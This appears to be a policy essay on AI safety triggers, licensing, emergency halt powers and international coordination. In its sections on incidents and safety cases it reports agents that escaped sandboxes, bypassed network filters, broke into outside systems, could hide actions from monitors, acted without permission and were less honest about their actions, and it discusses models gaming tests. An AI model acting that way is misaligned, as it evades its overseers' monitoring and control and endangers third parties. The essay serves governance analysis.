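After the security alert of June 27, OpenAI's staff had to decide on the spot whether to stop the test that had caused it, and they let the test continue. OpenAI could have made that decision in advance by setting a trigger, which is an observable condition that obliges someone to take a stated action. If it had required any test to end when an agent reached the internet without permission, staff would only have had to establish whether an agent had done so.

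### Why decide beforehand

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree on what would show that it is dangerous. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) builds on this with commitments in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. People can support such a promise without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Those who expect it next year think the promise will soon bring strong safeguards, while those who expect it never to arrive think the promise will require little more than some testing.

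Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Competition is the other reason to decide early. A company with a finished model and a rival close behind loses money every week it waits, so its managers have a reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. They can judge more fairly a year earlier, when they don't yet know which model the rule will delay. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist written triggers because they take away flexibility that may be valuable under competitive pressure. This resistance is some evidence that companies expect such triggers to bind them.

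Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players must jointly contribute enough to prevent a disaster. When they are unsure how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. A published trigger removes only part of this uncertainty, because each company then knows what the others have promised to do but not where the danger begins.

### Writing a trigger

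The designer has to choose an indicator, set a level, leave a margin, name who acts and state the action. Karnofsky's main example, about chemical and biological weapons, covers all five:

| Step | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much a model helps a malicious person to make and release a weapon of mass destruction |
| Level | Someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, would have more than about a 10% chance of success |
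| Margin | The developer acts when tests suggest that the model is near this level |
| Who acts | The developer, with outside auditors and eventually a regulator to check |
| Action | Release the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get this help, and store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Otherwise, neither release nor store it |

Companies have sometimes failed to specify in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability level requires. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind's framework listed capability levels and safeguards, but the company decided case by case how to match them. An outsider could have learned that a model had reached a level without knowing what the company then had to do.

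The choice of indicator matters most when setting a trigger. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, so a regulator using that indicator can act before the model exists. But computing power is a poor guide to a model's ability, as DeepSeek's low-cost model showed, and a limit written into a statute can soon go out of date. Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to test than which to stop.

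Tested capability is a more direct sign of danger, and a test can reveal it before anyone gets hurt. In the best test of Karnofsky's trigger, researchers would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but researchers could set tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat program, to find out which steps novices most need help with. The usual method, which is much cheaper, is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly probably couldn't give much useful help with making a weapon, but a good score doesn't show that a model could.

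Incidents happen in the real world, so they are harder to dismiss than test scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The drawback is that the warning comes after the failure. Incident triggers also need a definition of an incident, which the United States and China have not yet supplied for the AI incident channel they agreed in September 2026. Incident triggers suit harms that build up through many small events, such as fraud, for which Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit.

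Estimated risk is the quantity a regulator cares about. It reflects safeguards as well as abilities, so a capable model with strong safeguards can count as safer than a weaker one that anyone can misuse. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. But an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is mostly a judgement, and a company that wants to release a model can usually find a defensible estimate below the threshold.

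These indicators work best together. A regulator can use computing power to decide which models to test, test results to decide which safeguards those models need, and incidents to find out what the tests missed. Risk estimates are more useful for setting the trigger levels in advance, when people can argue about them without a launch date approaching.

### How much margin to leave

If safeguards take time to build, the developer has to start before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the response takes twelve. The capability will double three times before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger must sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

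trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−*r*/*d*),

where *r* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time. If models become dangerous when they can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the trigger should be at 5 hours.

The response time includes the wait for the next test. If a developer tests every three months, a model may cross the line just after one test and go undetected until the next. *r* can then be as long as 15 months, which lowers the trigger to about 3 hours. With six months between tests, the trigger falls to about 1 hour 45 minutes. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter one encouraged rushed tests. That is a good reason, but a longer interval requires a wider margin.

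The margin can also be wrong if the growth rate changes. With the trigger at 5 hours, a capability that doubles every eight months takes two years to reach 40 hours. The safeguards are ready a year before anyone needs them, and users may lose a year of useful service. If it doubles every three months, it reaches 40 hours after nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. A faster response reduces both problems. If the developer could put safeguards in place in four months, the trigger could rise to 20 hours. A government that prepares well can therefore wait longer before intervening.

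All of this requires a scale on which "one eighth as dangerous" means something. Task length provides one for hacking, but nobody has a similar scale for how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer based on a sixfold increase in model scale. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

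### False alarms and misses

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average it will give

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 hits
- 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false alarms
- 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 misses.

Only 1.8 of the 6.7 alarms, or about 27%, are real. If every alarm stopped a product launch, companies would soon have several examples of pointless delay to show legislators. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while misses let harm build up unseen.

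The first alarm should therefore lead to a mild response, such as a short hold and a second test. If the second test has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first, 1.62 dangerous models and about 0.25 harmless ones will fail both on average, so about 87% of the models that fail both are dangerous. The number of dangerous models missed rises from 0.2 to 0.38. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a dangerous model could do. If one miss could kill millions of people, the regulator should keep precautions in place for every model that fails the first test, even though most of those models are harmless.

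These percentages depend on how hard the testers try. Karnofsky notes that a model may show an ability only when testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it better tools. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. But if weak testing cut the catch rate in the example from 90% to 60%, the misses would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because it may pass by recalling similar problems from its training data.

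### How the companies' triggers have held

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on these and other safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models had reached the policy's threshold, though it had not confirmed that they had. This is the best evidence that a voluntary trigger can work, although it comes from the company itself.

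In the same month, Anthropic made the accompanying security standard easier to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company is not firmly bound by a standard that it can edit in the month the standard first applies.

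Anthropic also found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to support a strong argument that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A wider margin would have given the researchers more time, but it wouldn't have made their results clearer.

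METR had a similar problem with its measure of task length. In June 2026 it obtained three incompatible readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a trigger had fallen between the lowest and highest readings, OpenAI could have reported that the model had crossed it or that it hadn't. A trigger therefore needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's rule in 2025 was to apply the safeguards if in doubt, which is sensible when their burden is manageable. The rule is much harder to follow when the required action is to stop development.

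Anthropic's largest revision to its scaling policy changed when the company must pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this with a promise to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it kept a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic would delay until its own were as good. If rivals are close behind and careless,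 the policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also believes that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, and cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains a further justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive response or even a pause. Removing that consequence may make the company's risk reports more honest, but it also means the company has to do less when a report is alarming.

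Karnofsky advocated the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The argument about rivals is serious, but Karnofsky had suggested a narrower answer to it in 2024. A company could include an escape clause that released it from its promise if a less careful developer came close to building a more capable model, and the promise would stay in force until then. Anthropic instead gave up the general promise while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

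Anthropic has also kept rewriting its thresholds. Version 3.0 had one for models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had made the threshold stricter by covering weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. However, the model now has to replace expertise that a team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, which is harder than significantly helping. An outsider can't easily tell whether the new threshold is stricter overall, or compare a model tested in March with one tested in August.

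Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably the cause. That would mean two years of progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic can act when it expects the doubling, but if it waits to observe it, the trigger will have no margin.

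Under the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could not release a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, or further develop one that scored "critical". In September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, then released it with restrictions. The release would not necessarily have broken the 2024 rule, which applied to the score after safeguards, because the restrictions could have lowered that score. OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring the model Critical. But it decided for itself whether the restrictions were sufficient, which was the judgement that competition was most likely to distort.

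In these few cases, triggers led companies to add filters and limit access. None shows a company giving up a model for long because a threshold required it.

### Which problems would legal force solve?

Legal force would help most with the problem of companies rewriting their own triggers, because a developer cannot amend a statute the week before a launch. A statute also binds domestic competitors, but not foreign ones, which removes part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that governments might be able to base regulation on tested if-then commitments in as little as two years or so. The laws California and New York have since passed still leave companies considerable freedom over what their safety frameworks contain. Under the flexible laws that Winter and Bullock favour, an agency, but not a company, could raise or lower a trigger without a new law.

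Mengesha proposes a public registry as an intermediate step. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also put up bonds, which they would lose if a trigger tripped and they did nothing. The bonds would make breaking a promise expensive, but they would also encourage companies to set triggers so high that they never trip. Mengesha therefore proposes rewarding better plans, for instance with access to publicly funded computing power, and having an independent panel write the scenarios and the auditing criteria.

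Making the triggers legally binding would solve only part of the problem of gaming, and could make it worse. If a high score can legally delay a product, a developer has more reason to test half-heartedly or to train a model to do badly on the test's particular questions. The law would have to assign testing to someone other than the developer, give them enough access and time to do it well, and punish developers who conceal results. Even then, a model that recognises the test might manipulate it, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in Version 3.0 and that no statute can prevent.

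The law also cannot solve the problem of danger that arrives without a measurable step. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had a similar structure to earlier models but could learn a new task from a few examples because it was larger. No one will have set a trigger for an ability that no one has thought of. Danger can also fall between the categories in a company's framework. Mengesha describes a model that escapes from its developer's computers but cannot improve itself, and argues that current frameworks have no explicit trigger for this case.

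Some precautions work without a prediction. Karnofsky points out that good security for model weights helps against many dangers, including some that nobody has identified. Full reviews on fixed dates, such as the risk report that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, don't require a prediction either.

Officials will still need some discretion to act when no trigger has been met. Kolt and colleagues support flexible standards because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. But they note that the EU can add AI systems to the AI Act's high-risk list without it being clear what information would lead it to do so. Officials with that kind of discretion can always wait for more evidence, so discretion should supplement the triggers rather than replace them.

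## Licensing and the power to stop

A trigger achieves nothing if the person it obliges to act lacks the power to do so. People who call for AI licensing often want three such powers at once. Prior permission means nobody may start an activity until an authority agrees to it. Withdrawal means the authority can end a permission it has given. An emergency halt stops an activity immediately, whether or not it needed permission to begin. A government can have one of these powers without the others, and they address different dangers.

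### When each power is necessary

A halt works only if it is fast enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible.

An incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 gives some idea of the left side. An agent in a training run bypassed the company's network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic stop then failed, and engineers ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. An agent might have done something much worse in those roughly three hours.

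If a step can cause harm that becomes irreversible almost at once, no halt can be fast enough, so someone has to control the step beforehand. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because copies spread within hours. A ban would also prevent publication, so licensing is better only if some applicants deserve approval and the authority can tell which ones.

Permission granted before training is not enough on its own, because some dangers appear only after a model exists. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. A newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. An official who had approved the newer model's training based on the older ones would have misjudged how it would behave, and would have needed a way to halt the work.

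Withdrawal deals with slower changes. A permission may be sound when the authority grants it and unsound six months later, because someone has found a new jailbreak or the company has stopped following its own plan. Without a power to withdraw, the authority would have to wait for an emergency or for the licence to expire.

The modern debate over licensing goes back largely to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). They argue that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly. They propose safety standards, reporting to regulators and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing is one of their options for enforcement, and another is an agency that finds and punishes violations. They would consider requiring licences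 for deployment, and possibly for development, but only for the highest-risk activities.

### What should need a licence?

A legislature can require permission at five points, and each leaves something out.

| What needs permission | What the authority can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Using large numbers of chips | Large projects by unknown or banned developers | What an approved developer builds with them |
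| Starting a large training run | The creation of a dangerous model | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Using a new model inside the company | Unsafe automation of AI research | Misuse of everyday tasks, which are too numerous to approve one by one |
| Releasing a model | Misuse by customers and irreversible publication | Theft or loss of control before release |
| Operating as a frontier developer | Entry by careless companies | Dangers peculiar to one model |

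AI companies accept that some models are dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development too for one at the "Critical" level. A licence for release alone would be the easiest to run, since people can test a finished model, but it would miss those earlier dangers. A reasonable design would license the company as a whole and require separate approval for a few steps, such as the largest training runs, the first use of a new model in AI research and the publication of weights.

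A licensing law must also define which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is not precise enough for a regulation. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI suggested that developers should prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes each set capability threshold. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Both faults matter more in a licensing law than in research, because an applicant with a model near a threshold would have an incentive to choose the calculation that put it below. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

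A compulsory wait is a simpler alternative to approving each internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan.

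A two-month wait between generations would slow development most when automation was fastest. If each generation takes six months to build, the wait cuts the number of generations from 2 a year to 1.5. If AI reduces the building time to one month, the same wait cuts the number from 12 a year to 4. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which would still allow about 8 generations a year in the faster case. A wait doesn't require an official to judge the model, but it does nothing about a single generation that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

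### An application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to train a model it expects to pass the threshold. It gives the authority its training plan, its forecast of the model's abilities, its security arrangements and a list of results that would make it stop. It can't show what the model will do, because the model doesn't exist yet. The authority can therefore approve only the run's first stage. At each checkpoint the company tests the unfinished model, and it may continue only if the results fall within its forecast. A result outside the forecast is a reason to stop even if it looks harmless, because it means the company doesn't understand the model.

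The company applies again before it uses the finished model in its own research, and a third time before release. By then it has test results, transcripts and records of any incidents. For internal use, the authority mainly needs to know whether the model might escape or sabotage research, and whether spies might steal it. For release, it also needs evidence about what malicious customers could do with the model.

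Someone has to check this evidence. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal would have government agencies or licensed private organisations carry out compulsory tests. Private testers would be quicker to set up, but like auditors, they have a reason to be lenient with a paying client. The authority can reduce this problem by choosing the tester and billing the applicant. It should also make the final decision, so that the public knows whom to hold responsible.

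The law has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an overworked office will approve dangerous projects without reading about them, but if it counts as refusal, the office has little reason to hurry. It makes sense to treat silence as refusal for irreversible steps and as approval for the rest.

A company that is refused permission should be able to appeal to a tribunal whose members can follow the technical evidence. For irreversible steps, the refusal should stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise a judge might suspend the refusal and the company might publish the model's weights, which a later ruling for the authority could not undo.

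Annual licence renewal may be too slow. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company's newest models could complete tasks about six times as long by the end of a one-year licence. A company should therefore have to return to the authority early if its models gain a new ability, the tools they can use change, or it has a serious security breach.

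Revoking the licence of a model that runs on the developer's computers is straightforward in principle, because the developer can switch the model off, but revocation is useless once the weights have been published. Even with a hosted model, the authority may hesitate if hospitals and banks depend on the model, and a company that has become indispensable can exploit that hesitation. The authority therefore needs milder measures too, such as barring new customers or disabling the most dangerous functions, and customers need plans for losing the service.

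### Judging a safety case

The main document in the license application would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing an AI system as well as deploying it.

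A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For example, the main claim might be that a training run will not lead to an attack on anyone outside the company. The developer might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt one, that the sandbox would contain an attempt, and that monitors would catch whatever got through in time for someone to stop it. A reader can challenge each of these claims separately.

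OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly divides the technical side into alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings its own complications.

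*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's internal procedure for reviewing a training run's safety case. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for immediately pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a flaw that may invalidate a safety case.

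Giving each reviewer a veto catches more mistakes but also blocks more sound projects. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will spot it. If each also has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound project, they will block 27% of sound projects. A government could reasonably accept that rate for a handful of irreversible decisions, but not for routine ones. Real reviewers are less independent than this example assumes, especially if they work for the same company and all want the launch to go ahead.

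Reviewers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would still fail about 100 times in a million. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model that recognises tests may behave well through all 30,000.

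A licensing authority will rarely be able to confirm that a frontier model is safe, but it can more easily find out that a safety argument is wrong. During its pause in September, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Any safety case that relied on those sandboxes would have failed. OpenAI made repairs and said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. A licensing officer should ask whether agents could exploit more difficult routes unnoticed.

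A licence granted on this basis means that competent people tried to break the argument and failed. That is much weaker than a guarantee, but much better than taking the developer's word. The authority should publish how long these people tried, what access they had and which claims they could not test.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. OpenAI still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. A licensing law would take only that decision away from OpenAI.

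### The case against licensing

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating frontier laboratories lets companies with large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Contributors to the 2023 white paper included people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That is a good reason to check it for rules that favor their employers, though it does not make the contributors wrong.

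Fixed expenses do weigh more heavily on small projects. A $20 million safety case adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion project and 20% to that of a $100 million one. A legislature can exempt projects below the threshold, charge fees in proportion to size and pay for small applicants' testing. Exemption is the best of these options because most start-ups don't train frontier models. But it doesn't help a newcomer that wants to overtake the leaders, which is the competitor they fear most. Preventing officials from misusing their power requires separate limits on the regulator.

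Another objection is that the government does not know enough to decide. Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing proposals run into a lack of technical consensus on the standards officials would apply. Hiring more staff would not fully answer this criticism, because nobody outside government has those standards either.

A narrow scheme could at least be staffed. If five developers each made four applications a year, and each application took ten experts a month to review, the authority would need about 17 full-time experts. A scheme that covered every internal use, or every company that adapts a model, would need hundreds and would probably end up approving forms. Lack of knowledge is therefore a strong argument against broad licensing. It is a weaker argument against licensing irreversible steps, because without a licence the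 developer would make the same decision, lacking the same standards and with more to gain than the authority from saying yes.

Open models present the hardest conflict. A developer that publishes weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, so a consistent authority would hold it to the strictest standard and might approve almost no open models. Society would then lose independent research, cheaper products and some protection against concentrated power. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling training costs make it very hard to keep such models from spreading. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the market, so flaws in a few models could affect many products.

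Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $12 million in four years. Far more groups could then afford it, and a licensing office would struggle to find them all, so licensing could only delay the spread of the ability. The delay may still be valuable, but only if hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers use it to prepare. An authority can limit the damage by assessing what a new open model adds to those already available. If it adds very little, refusing permission would protect nobody.

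Critics also fear that a licence will create false confidence. Customers may stop asking questions once a company has one, and companies may focus on passing the licensing test and neglect everything else. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he makes the related argument that we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the culture inside the companies.

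Robinson is right that a determined company can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. A regulator cannot order a company to have a good culture, but it can make bad habits expensive. One way is to keep developers liable for harm after they receive a licence, as Amodei's plan would. The legal defence proposed in California's SB 813 would have done the opposite, by making certification more valuable and weakening the incentive to be careful.

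### The powers that governments have

The European Commission has the broadest standing powers of the governments discussed here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the EU's code and California's law, so the rules already affect how at least one American developer documents its work.

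The Commission can have a model withdrawn, but a developer doesn't need its approval before releasing one. A recall cannot retrieve weights that have already been published. Because the Commission's authority comes from the European market, an American company could stop selling a model there and keep running it in America.

The United States has no federal licensing law. Amodei's outline of November 30 is the most detailed recent proposal from a company. It would require risk assessments before internal training and use as well as before release, and would let the government block a model whose abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In October, before the outline appeared, safety advocates complained that a leaked Anthropic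 bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Some legislators want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. It also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, expects the debate to resume when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

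The government has nevertheless shown that it can take a frontier model out of use within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

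The order was very imprecise. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the government had not ordered a general shutdown. It had restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check quickly enough for its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. American customers lost access even though the order did not cover them. But the order did not forbid American staff to continue developing the models, and the danger of losing control might be greatest during development.

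The letter to Anthropic also gave no specific details of the security concern. Some secrecy may have been justified, but a company that doesn't know what worried the government cannot show that it has solved the problem. An emergency law should require officials to explain their reasons at least in confidence, specify what would end the order, and justify the order to a court within days. Otherwise the order is hard to obey sensibly or to challenge.

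### Stopping and restarting in 2026

The companies' own pauses provide better evidence about halting development.

| Work that stopped | For how long | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, from July | Varied; a significant number of jobs were still on hold on August 18 | Stronger isolation for each job |
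| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, in the summer | Two weeks | Tougher research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller runs, tests of safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, from September 20 | 11 days | Simulated attacks, repairs and tighter limits on internet access |
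| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks | Better security for the weights and better alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pauses to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Anthropic also stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and the model had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission.

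These pauses show that a company can interrupt training, repair its systems and carry on, although opponents of a halt sometimes talk as though no developer could survive one. OpenAI says the changes caused great expense and delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its delay (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026), but one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about pauses. The pauses were also short, so their outcome is little evidence of what would happen in a year-long halt, which would give rivals time to overtake and staff time to leave.

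The failed switch of September 20 is a more practical warning. In August OpenAI had adopted a sensible rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Its later guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. Neither rule would have repaired the switch, since an employee acknowledged that alert within three minutes. A company should regularly stop real training runs as a drill, with a regulator watching, because a legal power to halt is worth little if the machine does not stop when someone gives the order.

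Restarting needs as much care as stopping. American agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents on October 16, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise operators to preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and to check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. They also advise senior leaders to let training resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. This is good advice, but it relies on the leaders who lose most from waiting.

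OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after its September pause, and announced this on October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In each case, the developer decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. An emergency law should let the developer stop whenever it likes, but require an outside inspector to check the fixes before the most dangerous work resumes.

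## Coordinating between countries and verifying compliance

The American order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use within hours because Anthropic is an American company, but a developer in Beijing could have ignored such an order. A government that restrains only its own developers therefore has to consider whether the dangerous work will stop or move abroad.

Suppose ten developers around the world each have a 2% chance per year of causing a global disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Strict rules then reduce the risk from nine of the developers to 0.2% each. If the tenth developer's risk stays at 2%, the total falls to about 3.75%. But if investors, staff and customers move to the tenth and its risk rises to 20%, the total is 21.4%, which is higher than before the rules even though nine of the ten developers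 became safer.

### When one country can act alone

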